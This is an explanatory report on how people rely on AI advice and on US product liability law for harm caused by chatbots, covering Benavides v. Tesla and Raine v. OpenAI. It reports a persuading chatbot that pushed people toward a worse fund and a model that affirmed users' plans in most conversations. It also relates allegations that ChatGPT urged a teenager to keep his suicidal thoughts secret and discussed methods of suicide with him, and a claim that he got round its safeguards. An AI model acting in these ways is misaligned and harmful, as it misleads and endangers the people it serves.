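In a financial experiment, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of good choices by more than 20 percentage points. When it promoted the worse fund, that share fell by almost 30 percentage points. Human advisers with an incentive to persuade also moved people towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less. The chatbot was trying to persuade people, so an ordinary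 assistant that makes an honest mistake may influence them less.

Trust does not always change behaviour. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The experiment had 572 participants, including the human advisers. People rated the AI 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human advisers, which is a large difference. Yet average donations did not differ significantly between the groups. They were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice.

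One likely reason is that the AI affirmed people's plans in 87% of conversations, against 47% for human advisers. When the researchers put the decision directly to the model, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, but in conversation it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. An adviser that adapts to what people already want will not change their decisions much. This is fairly harmless for a donation, but more worrying for someone who has already half decided to stop taking their tablets, because agreement removes a reason to reconsider.

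### Medical decisions with an assistant's help

People can also rely too little on good advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios to work through as if they were at home (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Another four doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except for a control group, who used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

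| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| **Models alone, average** | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| **People using the models** | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people with an AI model were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times theirs.

Bean and colleagues traced the problem to the conversations. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of them, much less often than when they received the whole scenario at once. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information, and only seven of those users added more symptoms later. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, but the model told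 one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

People often failed to pick out the right answer even when it appeared in the conversation. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions people then listed themselves, 38.7% were correct, so their own judgement improved only slightly on the models' suggestions. One participant explained a choice with "the AI seemed pretty confident".

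The researchers collected these answers between August and October 2024, and several generations of models have come out since. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but consider it unclear whether users will do better too. Users may not, because the tested models could already answer most of the questions correctly on their own. Scores on medical exam questions did not predict how well people did with a model, and simulations with another model playing the patient predicted it poorly. A newer model that asks better questions could close much of the gap between its own performance and its users', but a developer can only find out by testing it with people.

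### Invented citations in court

Court records show that some people rely on AI output without checking it. Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, typically a citation to a case that doesn't exist. It also includes a few in which someone alleged AI use but the court did not confirm it. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a total of 712 at the end of December 2025, with about 90% of the decisions dating from that year. Vaquill (2026), a legal software vendor, reported that the total had roughly tripled to 2,184 by 12 October 2026, with 1,492 of the decisions American. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) adds that most involve people representing themselves.

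The count doesn't measure how often people who use AI file invented citations, because nobody knows how many court papers contain AI-written text. Some of the growth must come from wider use of AI and from more alert judges. But the count also misses a lot because, as National Magazine points out, figures of this kind include only what judges catch and write about.

Citations are among the easiest parts of an assistant's output to check, because a lawyer can look up the case in a legal database. Lawyers have a professional duty to check, and courts have punished them for failing to since 2023. Yet Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, observes that the problem persists despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses. The output of specialist products also needs checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which leading legal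 research tools invented material at rates of 17% to 33%.

Some lawyers skip a check that takes a few minutes even though they risk a penalty, so it would be unrealistic to expect a parent with a feverish child at night to check a dose every time. The comparison is limited because the database leaves out lawyers who checked their citations. But a developer that relies on users' checks for safety should expect many users to skip them.

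### What has happened to disclaimers in the answers

Many assistants used to remind people in medical answers that they were not doctors. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions, asking each question three times. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model and in 0.97% of answers from the 2025 models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave none.

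The 2022 starting point is less solid than it looks because it comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which included disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety. Even in 2022, a parent who asked about fever medicine would hardly ever have seen a disclaimer.

Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall in disclaimers for medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but their result is harder to accept. By their own figures, one of the four 2025 models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, included disclaimers in 68.8% of its answers about chest X-rays and about a quarter of those about mammograms and skin, so a simple average of the four would be well above 1%.

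They also counted only explicit statements about the model's own limits, not advice to see a doctor. Reis (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, counted both. In July 2025 the research team sent 227 questions from real patients to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Of the 908 answers, 97% indicated that the patient should consult a professional, and the advice was more pressing in more urgent cases. Grok 3 never gave a disclaimer in answer to the other team's questions, but 89% of its answers here explicitly or urgently referred people to a professional.

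The questions differed, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that models largely stopped describing their own limits while still referring people to doctors. This is arguably an improvement for someone with worrying symptoms, who can act on "see a doctor today" but not on "I am an AI".

Later tests show that disclaimers are still common in some settings and absent in others. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included a disclaimer in every written answer about low back pain, but in none of their answers to questions with images. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays, but Sharma and colleagues found none when they asked the November 2024 version of the same model about mammograms.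 Differences in wording, model version and means of access could all contribute to this variation, and a patient has no way of knowing whether to expect a disclaimer.

Disclaimers also don't reliably mark the riskier answers. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* examined ten invented eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, there was almost no linear correlation between how often its answers about a case carried a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful, so someone who took more care when they saw a disclaimer would have gained little from it.

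### Whether warnings change what people do

A general warning can help only if it tells people something they don't already know or makes them stop and think. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, surveyed 960 Americans and found wide awareness that AI systems make things up. A line under the text box saying that the assistant can make mistakes therefore probably tells most readers nothing new.

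In the British trial, Luettgau and colleagues told all participants that the advice came from a language model and that they should treat it with caution. Three-quarters of those in the advice groups followed it anyway. Because everyone received the warning, the trial can't show how many more would have followed the advice without it. But it does show that many volunteers will still rely on a model's advice after researchers give them a clear general warning.

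The investment experiment tested something closer to a specific warning. In one version, Greubel and colleagues presented the chatbot as belonging to a bank and disclosed that the bank had an interest in the choice. This gave people a good reason to distrust the advice, but it made no difference to the chatbot's influence. People learned why the adviser might be biased, but not that the fund it recommended was worse.

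Labels can affect what people think of advice. Reis cites research in which people were more critical of medical advice when it carried an AI label, even though the content was identical. Yet in a donation experiment, Maier and colleagues truthfully told participants whether they were talking to an AI, and those talking to an AI rated their adviser more highly. The settings differ, since the medical research compared AI with human experts and the donation experiment compared it with other members of the public. Live conversation may also win people over in a way that labelled text does not.

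The content of the answer seems to matter more. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues that varied how well an AI system justified its moral advice. People seldom adopted the badly justified advice. This is encouraging, because it means that people assess what they read. It also suggests that people are more likely to notice a doubt expressed within the answer than a fixed notice below it. For example, an assistant that withholds a dose until it knows the child's weight also tells the parent exactly what information is missing.

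Friction, meaning an extra step before someone gets or uses an answer, could work in a similar way. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, many people left out important symptoms, and most of them never supplied the missing details. An assistant that asked for these details before answering would address this problem. Models can already ask follow-up questions. In the study of children's hip X-rays, Gemini 1.5 Pro asked at least one in 98% of its answers, and Claude and GPT-4o did so in about 61%.

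The case for such questions is based on how the failures happened. A trial comparing the same assistant with and without the questions would give stronger evidence. A developer could run one on its own product by adding the questions, or a warning, for a random half of its users.

### When reliance helps

Relying on a model is often sensible. In the investment experiment, people who listened to the honest chatbot made better choices. In the medical study, the models alone named a relevant condition almost three times as often as the people using them. Many participants would therefore have done better to give the model all the details and trust it more. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) found that leading models also outperformed crowdsourced human advisers on questions about well-being.

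Luettgau and colleagues found no lasting gain in well-being from personal advice compared with a chat about hobbies. But the benefit may be greater for people who have no better source of help, few of whom could have compared the assistant with a professional. For the tenant with the eviction notice, the alternative is an internet search or a guess, so a warning that scared them off a correct explanation would also do harm.

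The aim should therefore be for people to rely on answers that are right and to check those that may be wrong. Better models make the first part easier and the second harder. The number of errors that slip through depends on how many answers are wrong and on how many of those people check:

unnoticed errors = answers × error rate × share left unchecked

Suppose an assistant gets 200 of 1,000 answers wrong, and people check 80% of its answers and catch every error in the ones they check. They miss 40 errors. Its successor gets only 50 wrong, but because it is right so often, people check only 20% of its answers and again miss 40 errors. If they had still checked 80%, they would have missed 10.

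It is understandable that people check less as assistants become more accurate, because each error takes longer to find. If each check takes five minutes, finding one error takes an average of 25 minutes with the older assistant, 100 minutes with the newer one, and more than eight hours with one that is wrong once in a hundred answers. Few people would spend that long checking answers to everyday questions.

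The remaining errors also tend to be harder to recognise, because developers usually fix the obvious ones first. Participants in the medical study were already poor at telling wrong answers from correct ones. Models may also give fewer reminders to check their answers as they improve. Among the image models that Sharma and colleagues tested, the more accurate ones tended to give fewer disclaimers (correlation −0.64). But accuracy and disclaimers both changed over the same few years, so one need not have caused the other.

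Greater accuracy still helps. If the assistant got only ten answers in 1,000 wrong, at most ten errors could go unnoticed even if nobody checked anything, far fewer than the forty that careful users of the first assistant missed. But those ten would reach people who had lost the habit of checking, and one could be about a child's dose. Software can check for some errors instead. The Free Law Project, for which Hicks writes, builds free tools that compare AI-written legal work with real court records, and such software doesn't check less as errors become rarer.

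## Foreseeable misuse in American product liability

When someone relies on a chatbot's wrong answer and gets hurt, an American court may have to decide whether the company behind the chatbot should pay. Judges made most of the rules in cases about cars, drugs and machines, and the rules differ from state to state. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, summarises them in its Restatements, which courts often follow but don't have to. Lawyers still dispute whether a chatbot counts as a product, but the older cases do deal with companies that knew people would use a product in ways the company had not recommended.

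### From intended use to foreseeable use

In the 1960s carmakers argued that nobody buys a car to crash it. Roy Evans died when another car hit the left side of his 1961 Chevrolet station wagon, which had an X-shaped frame without side rails. In *Evans v. General Motors Corporation* (1966), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected his estate's claim by two votes to one. The majority accepted that General Motors could foresee collisions but held that a car's intended purpose did not include them. It added that nobody suggested the company had to fit cars with pontoons, even though it knew that people sometimes drive into water.

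Judge Kiley dissented. He thought a carmaker owed buyers reasonable protection against accidents that it could expect and that even careful drivers couldn't avoid. He also noted that General Motors, in advertising the 1959 Oldsmobile, had praised steel side rails as added protection against side impacts.

Two years later another federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, took Kiley's side in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968). Erling Larsen was driving a 1963 Chevrolet Corvair when a head-on collision pushed the steering shaft back into his head. The judges called the company's reading of intended use "much too narrow and unrealistic". People drive cars at speed and close to other cars. The judges cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars were at some time involved in an accident that injured or killed someone. They reasoned that a manufacturer that knows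 this can't escape responsibility by saying it doesn't intend its cars to crash.

The *Larsen* court did not require an accident-proof car, or "even one that floats on water", which answered the pontoon argument. General Motors could be liable only for the injury that a faulty design added to what the crash would have caused anyway. Manufacturers were still not liable for uses that were both unintended and unforeseeable. The Seventh Circuit overruled *Evans* in 1977, and courts across the country now generally follow *Larsen*.

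Because the Eighth Circuit included collisions that are the driver's own fault, its reasoning extends to careless use. It also fits a chat assistant's mistakes fairly well. A developer that measures its model's error rate and studies its logs knows that the assistant will tell some parents the wrong dose of fever medicine and that they will act on it, though no developer intends this. The harm is foreseeable even though most wrong answers hurt nobody, a fact that affects how much the developer should spend on preventing them.

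Foreseeability alone does not determine what a manufacturer owes. In *Schemel v. General Motors Corporation* (1967), the Seventh Circuit held that the company had no duty to conceal a car's reserve power in its advertising just because a wantonly negligent driver might misuse it. The court relied on *Evans*, so the decision is weaker authority today, but the concern behind it remains, because almost any useful product is dangerous in the hands of someone reckless enough.

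### Three kinds of defect

The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, which the institute published in 1998, divides defects into three kinds. A product has a **manufacturing defect** if it departs from its intended design, such as one bottle of fever medicine that is ten times too strong. The manufacturer is liable for this kind of defect no matter how careful it was. A **design defect** affects every unit, because the design itself is less safe than it reasonably should be. A **failure to warn** is a lack of reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk.

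Courts may not treat a wrong answer from an AI model as a manufacturing defect, although it resembles one in that the developer never wanted it. The crash victims in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about Tesla's Autopilot driving software, argued that mistakes in AI software might belong in this category. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida rejected the argument in a pretrial ruling, the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), because nothing suggested that the software in this car differed from what Tesla had designed. A parent who gets a wrong dose from a chat assistant is normally using the same model as everyone else, so the parent's claim would have to concern the model's design or warnings.

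This makes the claim harder to prove, because the parent's lawyers must show what was wrong with the design of a system that even its developer doesn't fully understand. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), proposes a way around this within negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. If a model clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance, a jury could hear the case without further proof that the developer was careless. Courts already apply a similar rule to ordinary products that malfunction.

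### Two tests for a defective design

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product "did not perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect" when someone used it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Juries can easily understand this test. A company's advertising matters under the test because consumers' expectations depend partly on what the company has promised them.

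The consumer expectations test can offer little protection when people expect little of a product. Li and colleagues found that most Americans know that AI systems make things up. A developer could use that finding to argue that its assistant was as unreliable as an ordinary consumer expected, even if a cheap safeguard would have prevented the injury. Jurors may also have no useful expectations about complex products. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's highest court therefore reserved the test for cases in which everyday experience is enough to judge how safe a product should have been.

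The **risk-utility test** looks instead at whether a better design was available. The plaintiff has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. The comparison behind this test resembles a formula for negligence that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody on board. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

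B < P × L

- **B** is the burden of the precaution, meaning what it costs to add and any usefulness that the product loses.
- **P** is the probability that harm will occur without the precaution.
- **L** is the size of the loss if the harm does occur.

B and P must cover the same period or the same number of uses. The formula also assumes that the precaution removes the whole risk, but few precautions do. If a precaution only lowers the probability of harm from P₀ to P₁, the better comparison is B < (P₀ − P₁) × L.

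Misuse affects P in the formula, which depends on how often people use the product in a certain way and how often that use leads to harm. A usage policy lowers P only to the extent that people follow it. A developer that forbids a use but sees in its logs that people continue it can't reasonably set P to zero.

B is easy to underestimate because it includes the loss of useful answers as well as the engineers' wages. If an assistant refuses more legal questions, people such as the tenant with the eviction notice lose answers they could have used. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to product liability for AI models partly because negligence gives more weight to benefits to people other than the developer and its customers.

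Courts seldom put numbers into the formula. The Eighth Circuit described it in a footnote as a balance of the likelihood and gravity of harm against the burden of effective precautions. States differ over which test to apply. The 1998 Restatement relies mainly on the alternative-design test. Florida lets plaintiffs use the consumer-expectations test, the risk-utility test, or both.

### Where misuse enters a case

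A manufacturer can raise the user's conduct at four points, and what it gains depends on which of them it wins.

| | What the court has to decide | If the manufacturer wins the point |
|---|---|---|
| **Duty** | Whether the manufacturer had to guard against this kind of use at all | The claim fails |
| **Defect** | Whether the product was reasonably safe for its foreseeable uses, including careless ones | The claim fails |
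| **Causation** | Whether the defect contributed substantially to the injury or the misuse alone caused it | The claim fails |
| **Comparative fault** | How much of the blame belongs to the user or someone else | The manufacturer usually pays less |

General Motors won *Evans* on the question of duty. Since *Larsen*, manufacturers have found it much harder to end a case on that question, so most of the argument about misuse now concerns the issues that come after it.

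An injury can have more than one legal cause. Manufacturers often blame the user's carelessness, but this does not rule out the defect as a legal cause if it also played a substantial part, unless the user's conduct was so extraordinary that it would be unfair to attribute the injury to the product. Predictable carelessness rarely meets that standard, especially if the design encouraged the carelessness, for example by making people trust the product too much.

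Under comparative fault, which is less drastic, the jury gives each person or company a percentage of the blame. If an injury costs $100,000 and the injured user bears 40% of the blame, the user recovers $60,000. At 60%, the user would recover $40,000 in some states, but nothing in the many states that reject claims from people who were mostly at fault. Florida adopted that rule for most negligence cases in 2023. A few states still reject a negligence claim from anyone who was even slightly at fault.

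Bystanders fare better than users under these rules. The child who gets the wrong dose did nothing wrong, and courts do not normally treat the parent's carelessness as the child's own. That carelessness can still reduce what the developer pays, because in many states each wrongdoer owes only its own share of the damages.

### Warnings, disclaimers and advertising

Until the 1990s the leading statement on warnings favoured manufacturers. Under a comment in the second Restatement, from 1965, a seller could assume that people would read and follow a warning, and a product that was safe if they did so was not defective. The 1998 Restatement rejects this. According to comment *l* to section 2, a manufacturer that can reasonably design a risk out of a product must do so rather than give a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. The stated reason is that some users never receive a warning,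 and others are inattentive or have too little reason to follow it.

One of its illustrations concerns a worker who slips on the back step of a moving garbage truck and gets his foot caught in the compactor. The truck carried a warning in large red letters to keep hands and feet away. He can still argue that the truck should have had a safer design, because he lost his balance and did not choose to ignore the warning. The British trial by Luettgau and colleagues supports a similar argument about chat assistants, because most people followed the advice despite a general caution.

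Warnings still matter under this rule. They may be the only reasonable precaution when no safer design exists or when a safer design would ruin the product, and they can reduce the manufacturer's share of the blame. If an assistant can ask for a child's weight before naming a dose, a safer design exists, so a warning under the text box is unlikely to be enough.

Disclaimers give manufacturers less protection from liability than warnings do. Under section 18 of the 1998 Restatement, disclaimers, waivers and similar contract terms do not bar or reduce an otherwise valid product liability claim for personal injury caused by a new product. Courts had been moving toward this rule since the early 1960s, when judges in New Jersey and California refused to let manufacturers use contract terms to escape liability for injuries. They reasoned that ordinary buyers have no real chance to negotiate such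 terms. The American Law Institute left open whether well-informed buyers with real bargaining power could agree to reduced liability in return for some benefit.

Section 18 covers injuries to people. If a chat assistant's advice costs an investor $50,000 and nobody is hurt, product liability law usually provides no remedy, and the contract matters far more. A clause that caps liability at $100 is therefore useful mainly in disputes over financial losses, and would be of little use against a valid product liability claim for a poisoned child.

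A jury may disregard a disclaimer even where it has some legal force. In *USA Trends and Developments*, Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), lawyers at the American firm BakerHostetler, describe hypothetical AI trials in which disclaimers and licence terms matter little once jurors hear that the company knew people would trust the product. They offer this as litigation advice, not as data from real verdicts. Their prediction seems realistic, because a disclaimer, like a ban in a usage policy, can count as evidence that the company foresaw the misuse.

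A company can also make an adequate warning ineffective by promoting the product too hard. The leading cases involved Chloromycetin, an antibiotic from Parke, Davis that could fatally damage the bone marrow. The company warned doctors, but its sales representatives and advertising encouraged them to prescribe the drug widely. In *Love v. Wolf* (1964), a California appeals court ordered a new trial because the patient's lawyer had behaved improperly, but it accepted the theory that heavy promotion could cancel a warning by leading doctors to disregard it.

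The California Supreme Court applied the theory in *Stevens v. Parke, Davis* (1973), a case about a patient's death. The court let the jury infer that the company's promotion had influenced her doctor, without direct proof that a particular advertisement had changed his mind. The doctor's negligence did not excuse the company, because careless prescribing was a foreseeable result of its sales campaign.

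These decisions matter for any developer that tells people in its terms not to rely on an assistant while inviting them to connect their medical records. But they still require a plaintiff who claims overpromotion to show that the advertising made the particular danger seem smaller. For example, an advertisement in which an assistant plans a holiday would do little to weaken a warning about medicine doses.

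### When manufacturers win

Some uses are unforeseeable. In *Daniell v. Ford Motor Company* (1984), a woman climbed into the trunk of a car intending to end her life, then changed her mind but was trapped for nine days. A federal court in New Mexico held that Ford did not have to foresee this use or install a release inside the trunk. But what is foreseeable can change with experience. After several children died in car trunks in 1998, federal regulators required inside releases in new cars. A court considering a similar accident today would have much more evidence of how people become trapped.

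How narrowly judges describe a use often decides the case. In *Moran v. Fabergé* (1975), a teenager poured cologne onto a lit candle to scent it, and the flame burned her friend. Fabergé could hardly have predicted that exact use, but Maryland's highest court upheld the jury's verdict against the company because it was enough to foresee that cologne might come near a flame in somebody's home. A similarly broad description would favour people injured by using AI, since a developer would need to foresee only that people will act on medical answers. A judge who finds this too broad could point out that a flame makes any bottle of that cologne dangerous, while most medical answers are harmless.

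Manufacturers also have no duty to warn about obvious dangers, because a warning adds nothing if everyone already knows the risk. The Eighth Circuit gave the examples that knives cut and axes split. But an obvious danger can still result from a bad design, and in 1976 New York's highest court abandoned a rule that had protected manufacturers from design claims over obvious dangers. It is now fairly obvious that AI can be wrong, but much less obvious which of its confident, well-written answers are wrong.

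A **sophisticated user** is someone whose training should have made them aware of the danger. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), the California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer did not have to warn a certified air-conditioning technician about a toxic gas that heated refrigerant can release, because such technicians could be expected to know about it. A developer could make the same argument about a lawyer who files citations that a model invented, because many courts have punished lawyers for doing so, but not about most people who represent themselves.

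Manufacturers can sometimes rely on an intermediary to pass on a warning. A drug company normally warns the doctor, who decides what the patient needs to know. A supplier of raw materials may also rely on a knowledgeable customer to warn users, but in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016) California's highest court required the supplier to show that it had actually and reasonably done so. A developer has a good argument of this kind if its model reaches patients only through a hospital, but not if a patient uses its chat assistant at home.

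Component suppliers have a related defence. Under the 1998 Restatement, they are generally liable only if the component itself is defective or if they substantially helped build it into a product that turned out to be defective. A developer that only sells access to its model could use this defence against claims over a start-up's medication adviser, unless the model's own errors were the defect.

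### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He had pressed the accelerator, taking the car to 62 mph, above Autopilot's limit of 45 mph on that road. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo. The crash killed Benavides Leon and seriously injured Angulo.

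Autopilot steered the car and controlled its speed, but the driver had to pay attention. Tesla warned in the owner's manual that the steering function was for use "only on highways and limited-access roads" and that drivers must never depend on it to choose a path. The software nevertheless let drivers activate Autopilot on two-lane country roads like this one.

Tesla's publicity also gave a different impression from the manual. Before McGee bought the car, Tesla claimed in a commercial that the driver was there only for legal reasons and that "The car is driving itself." Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in a 2017 talk that owners would be able to sleep in their moving cars in about two years. McGee testified that he knew the car was not self-driving and that he was responsible for it, but that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes and stop for a parked car.

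Tesla asked Judge Bloom to decide the case without a trial. She dismissed two of the four claims and left the other two, design defect and failure to warn, for a jury. At this stage a judge must view the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour, so her ruling shows what a jury could reasonably find, not what happened.

The plaintiffs' experts said that Tesla could have designed Autopilot to work only on suitable roads and to monitor drivers' attention better. General Motors already restricted its system to certain roads, and one of Tesla's experts admitted that Tesla could have done the same. Tesla replied that its design met industry standards, which let the driver decide where to use Autopilot. Bloom treated compliance with the standards as evidence in Tesla's favour but not as proof that the design was safe.

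On warnings, Tesla argued that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking at the road. Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and Tesla's publicity made it doubtful that people would find that danger obvious. In an internal Tesla survey in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) believed that a car with Autopilot could drive itself. Even a small share of such drivers is a serious risk on public roads.

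The messages on the car's screen told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. Bloom considered them closer to instructions than to warnings because they did not mention what could happen if a driver disobeyed. A notice that an assistant "can make mistakes" has a similar weakness. The manual did mention injury and death, but McGee had never read it. In Florida, not reading a warning usually defeats a claim that it was inadequate. Bloom made an exception because drivers could read the manual only electronically and one expert had testified that the warnings were hard to reach. A jury could therefore find that Tesla was to blame for McGee's not reading them. A developer that puts its only serious warning deep in its terms of service could likewise be blamed when users do not read it.

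Bloom dismissed the claim for negligent misrepresentation because the victims, who were standing beside a parked car, had not relied on anything Tesla said. There was also no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial. But the advertising still helped to show what an ordinary driver would expect and whether the danger was obvious, and it supported the claim for punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim. A company's advertising can therefore count against it even if nobody in the accident saw it.

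Tesla's records were also damaging. In the three months McGee owned the car, it locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention. He often pulled over, put the car into park and back into drive, and turned Autopilot on again. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access. An AI developer with logs of dangerous reliance on its assistant could be in the same position. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability discourages AI companies from investigating their own risks. But Tesla would have known of the danger even if it had kept fewer records, because federal investigators had recommended in 2017 that it limit Autopilot to suitable conditions.

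In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and McGee 67%. McGee was not a defendant at the trial because the victims had sued him separately and settled (Fortune, 2025). Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the amounts Tesla had to pay. Because Tesla owed only its own share of the compensation, dividing that share by 0.33 gives the full losses.

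| | Full loss | Tesla owes |
|---|---|---|
| **Benavides Leon's estate** | about $59 million | $19.5 million |
| **Dillon Angulo** | about $70 million | $23.1 million |
| **Punitive damages** | | $200 million |
| **Total** | about $129 million | $242.6 million |

Comparative fault thus saved Tesla about $86 million in compensation but did not reduce the punitive damages, which made up more than four-fifths of the total award against it. The jury blamed McGee more than Tesla, but it also thought Tesla deserved punishment for its own part.

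Tesla could still win similar cases. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, a jury cleared the company in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot-linked crash, in which the driver had been drinking. *Benavides* was the first such trial with a victim outside the car, whom nobody could accuse of misusing it.

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the award. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla objected in particular to the use of Musk's public claims as evidence. Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence more than supported the verdict. Tesla had earlier turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

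Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. In July the Chamber, a business lobby, and other groups asked the court to throw out the verdict. They object to a duty to install safety features that are not yet standard in the industry. The objection is serious because a jury looking back at one crash can always find a feature that would have prevented it. It is weaker here than in most cases because a competitor already had such a feature and investigators had recommended one two years before the crash.

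The punitive damages may be easier to attack. In February 2025 a Florida appeals court refused to allow them in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, because it considered the technology state of the art. Bloom distinguished that case, saying its record contained no comparable evidence of what Tesla knew and could have fixed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the judgment reversed or, failing that, the punitive award capped at three times the compensation. The cap would help Tesla only if the court counts just Tesla's share of the compensation, which would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. Three times the victims' full losses would be about $387 million, well above what the jury awarded.

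## The misuse defence in lawsuits over chatbots

The best-known lawsuit in which a developer has blamed a chatbot's user is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. Many similar lawsuits have followed. Most are at an early stage. OpenAI has answered some of the allegations, and judges have decided only a few preliminary points.

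### The claim and the defence in *Raine*

In the *First Amended Complaint* from their law firm, Edelson PC, the parents allege that ChatGPT was defectively designed and lacked adequate warnings. They argue each claim under negligence and under strict product liability, which doesn't require proof that OpenAI was careless.

Adam's parents say that in September 2024 he started asking ChatGPT about geometry, chemistry and Spanish grammar, a use that OpenAI certainly intended. By late autumn, they say, he was telling it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts. They allege that ChatGPT drew him away from his family, urged him to keep his thoughts secret and discussed methods of suicide with him. They call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" and blame features including a memory for personal details, a humanlike manner and a tendency to agree with users.

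They also allege that OpenAI loosened its rules. In 2022 ChatGPT refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, five days before releasing the model GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly instructed it to give people who raised the subject a space to feel heard, and not to change or quit the conversation. In February 2025 OpenAI allegedly took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and instructed the model to "take extra care in risky situations". According to the parents, Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

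OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. It denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and said the chatbot had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management. OpenAI also said that Adam had told ChatGPT he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it, and that people he had asked for help had ignored him.

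According to TechSpot, OpenAI pleaded that the harm resulted, in whole or in part, from Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. It cited terms that prohibit users from asking for advice about self-harm and tell them not to rely on output as their only source of truth. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* also reports OpenAI's claim that Adam repeatedly disguised his intentions to get around the safeguards.

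"Unforeseeable" is the least convincing word in that list. OpenAI's terms covered such conversations, and if the parents are right about the instructions, OpenAI had also told the model how to conduct them. But defendants tend to list every defence they might need, because they risk losing any they leave out, so the lawyers may have included the word only to be thorough.

OpenAI's argument that Adam disguised his intentions is stronger. If jurors accept it, they could decide that the safeguards were reasonable or that Adam's own conduct contributed to his death. The parents can reply that a distressed teenager who tries to get around a safeguard is also foreseeable. After the parents sued, OpenAI announced controls that alert parents when a teenager may be in distress. The family's lawyers will probably cite these controls to show that a safer design was possible, although courts restrict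 the use of later improvements as evidence.

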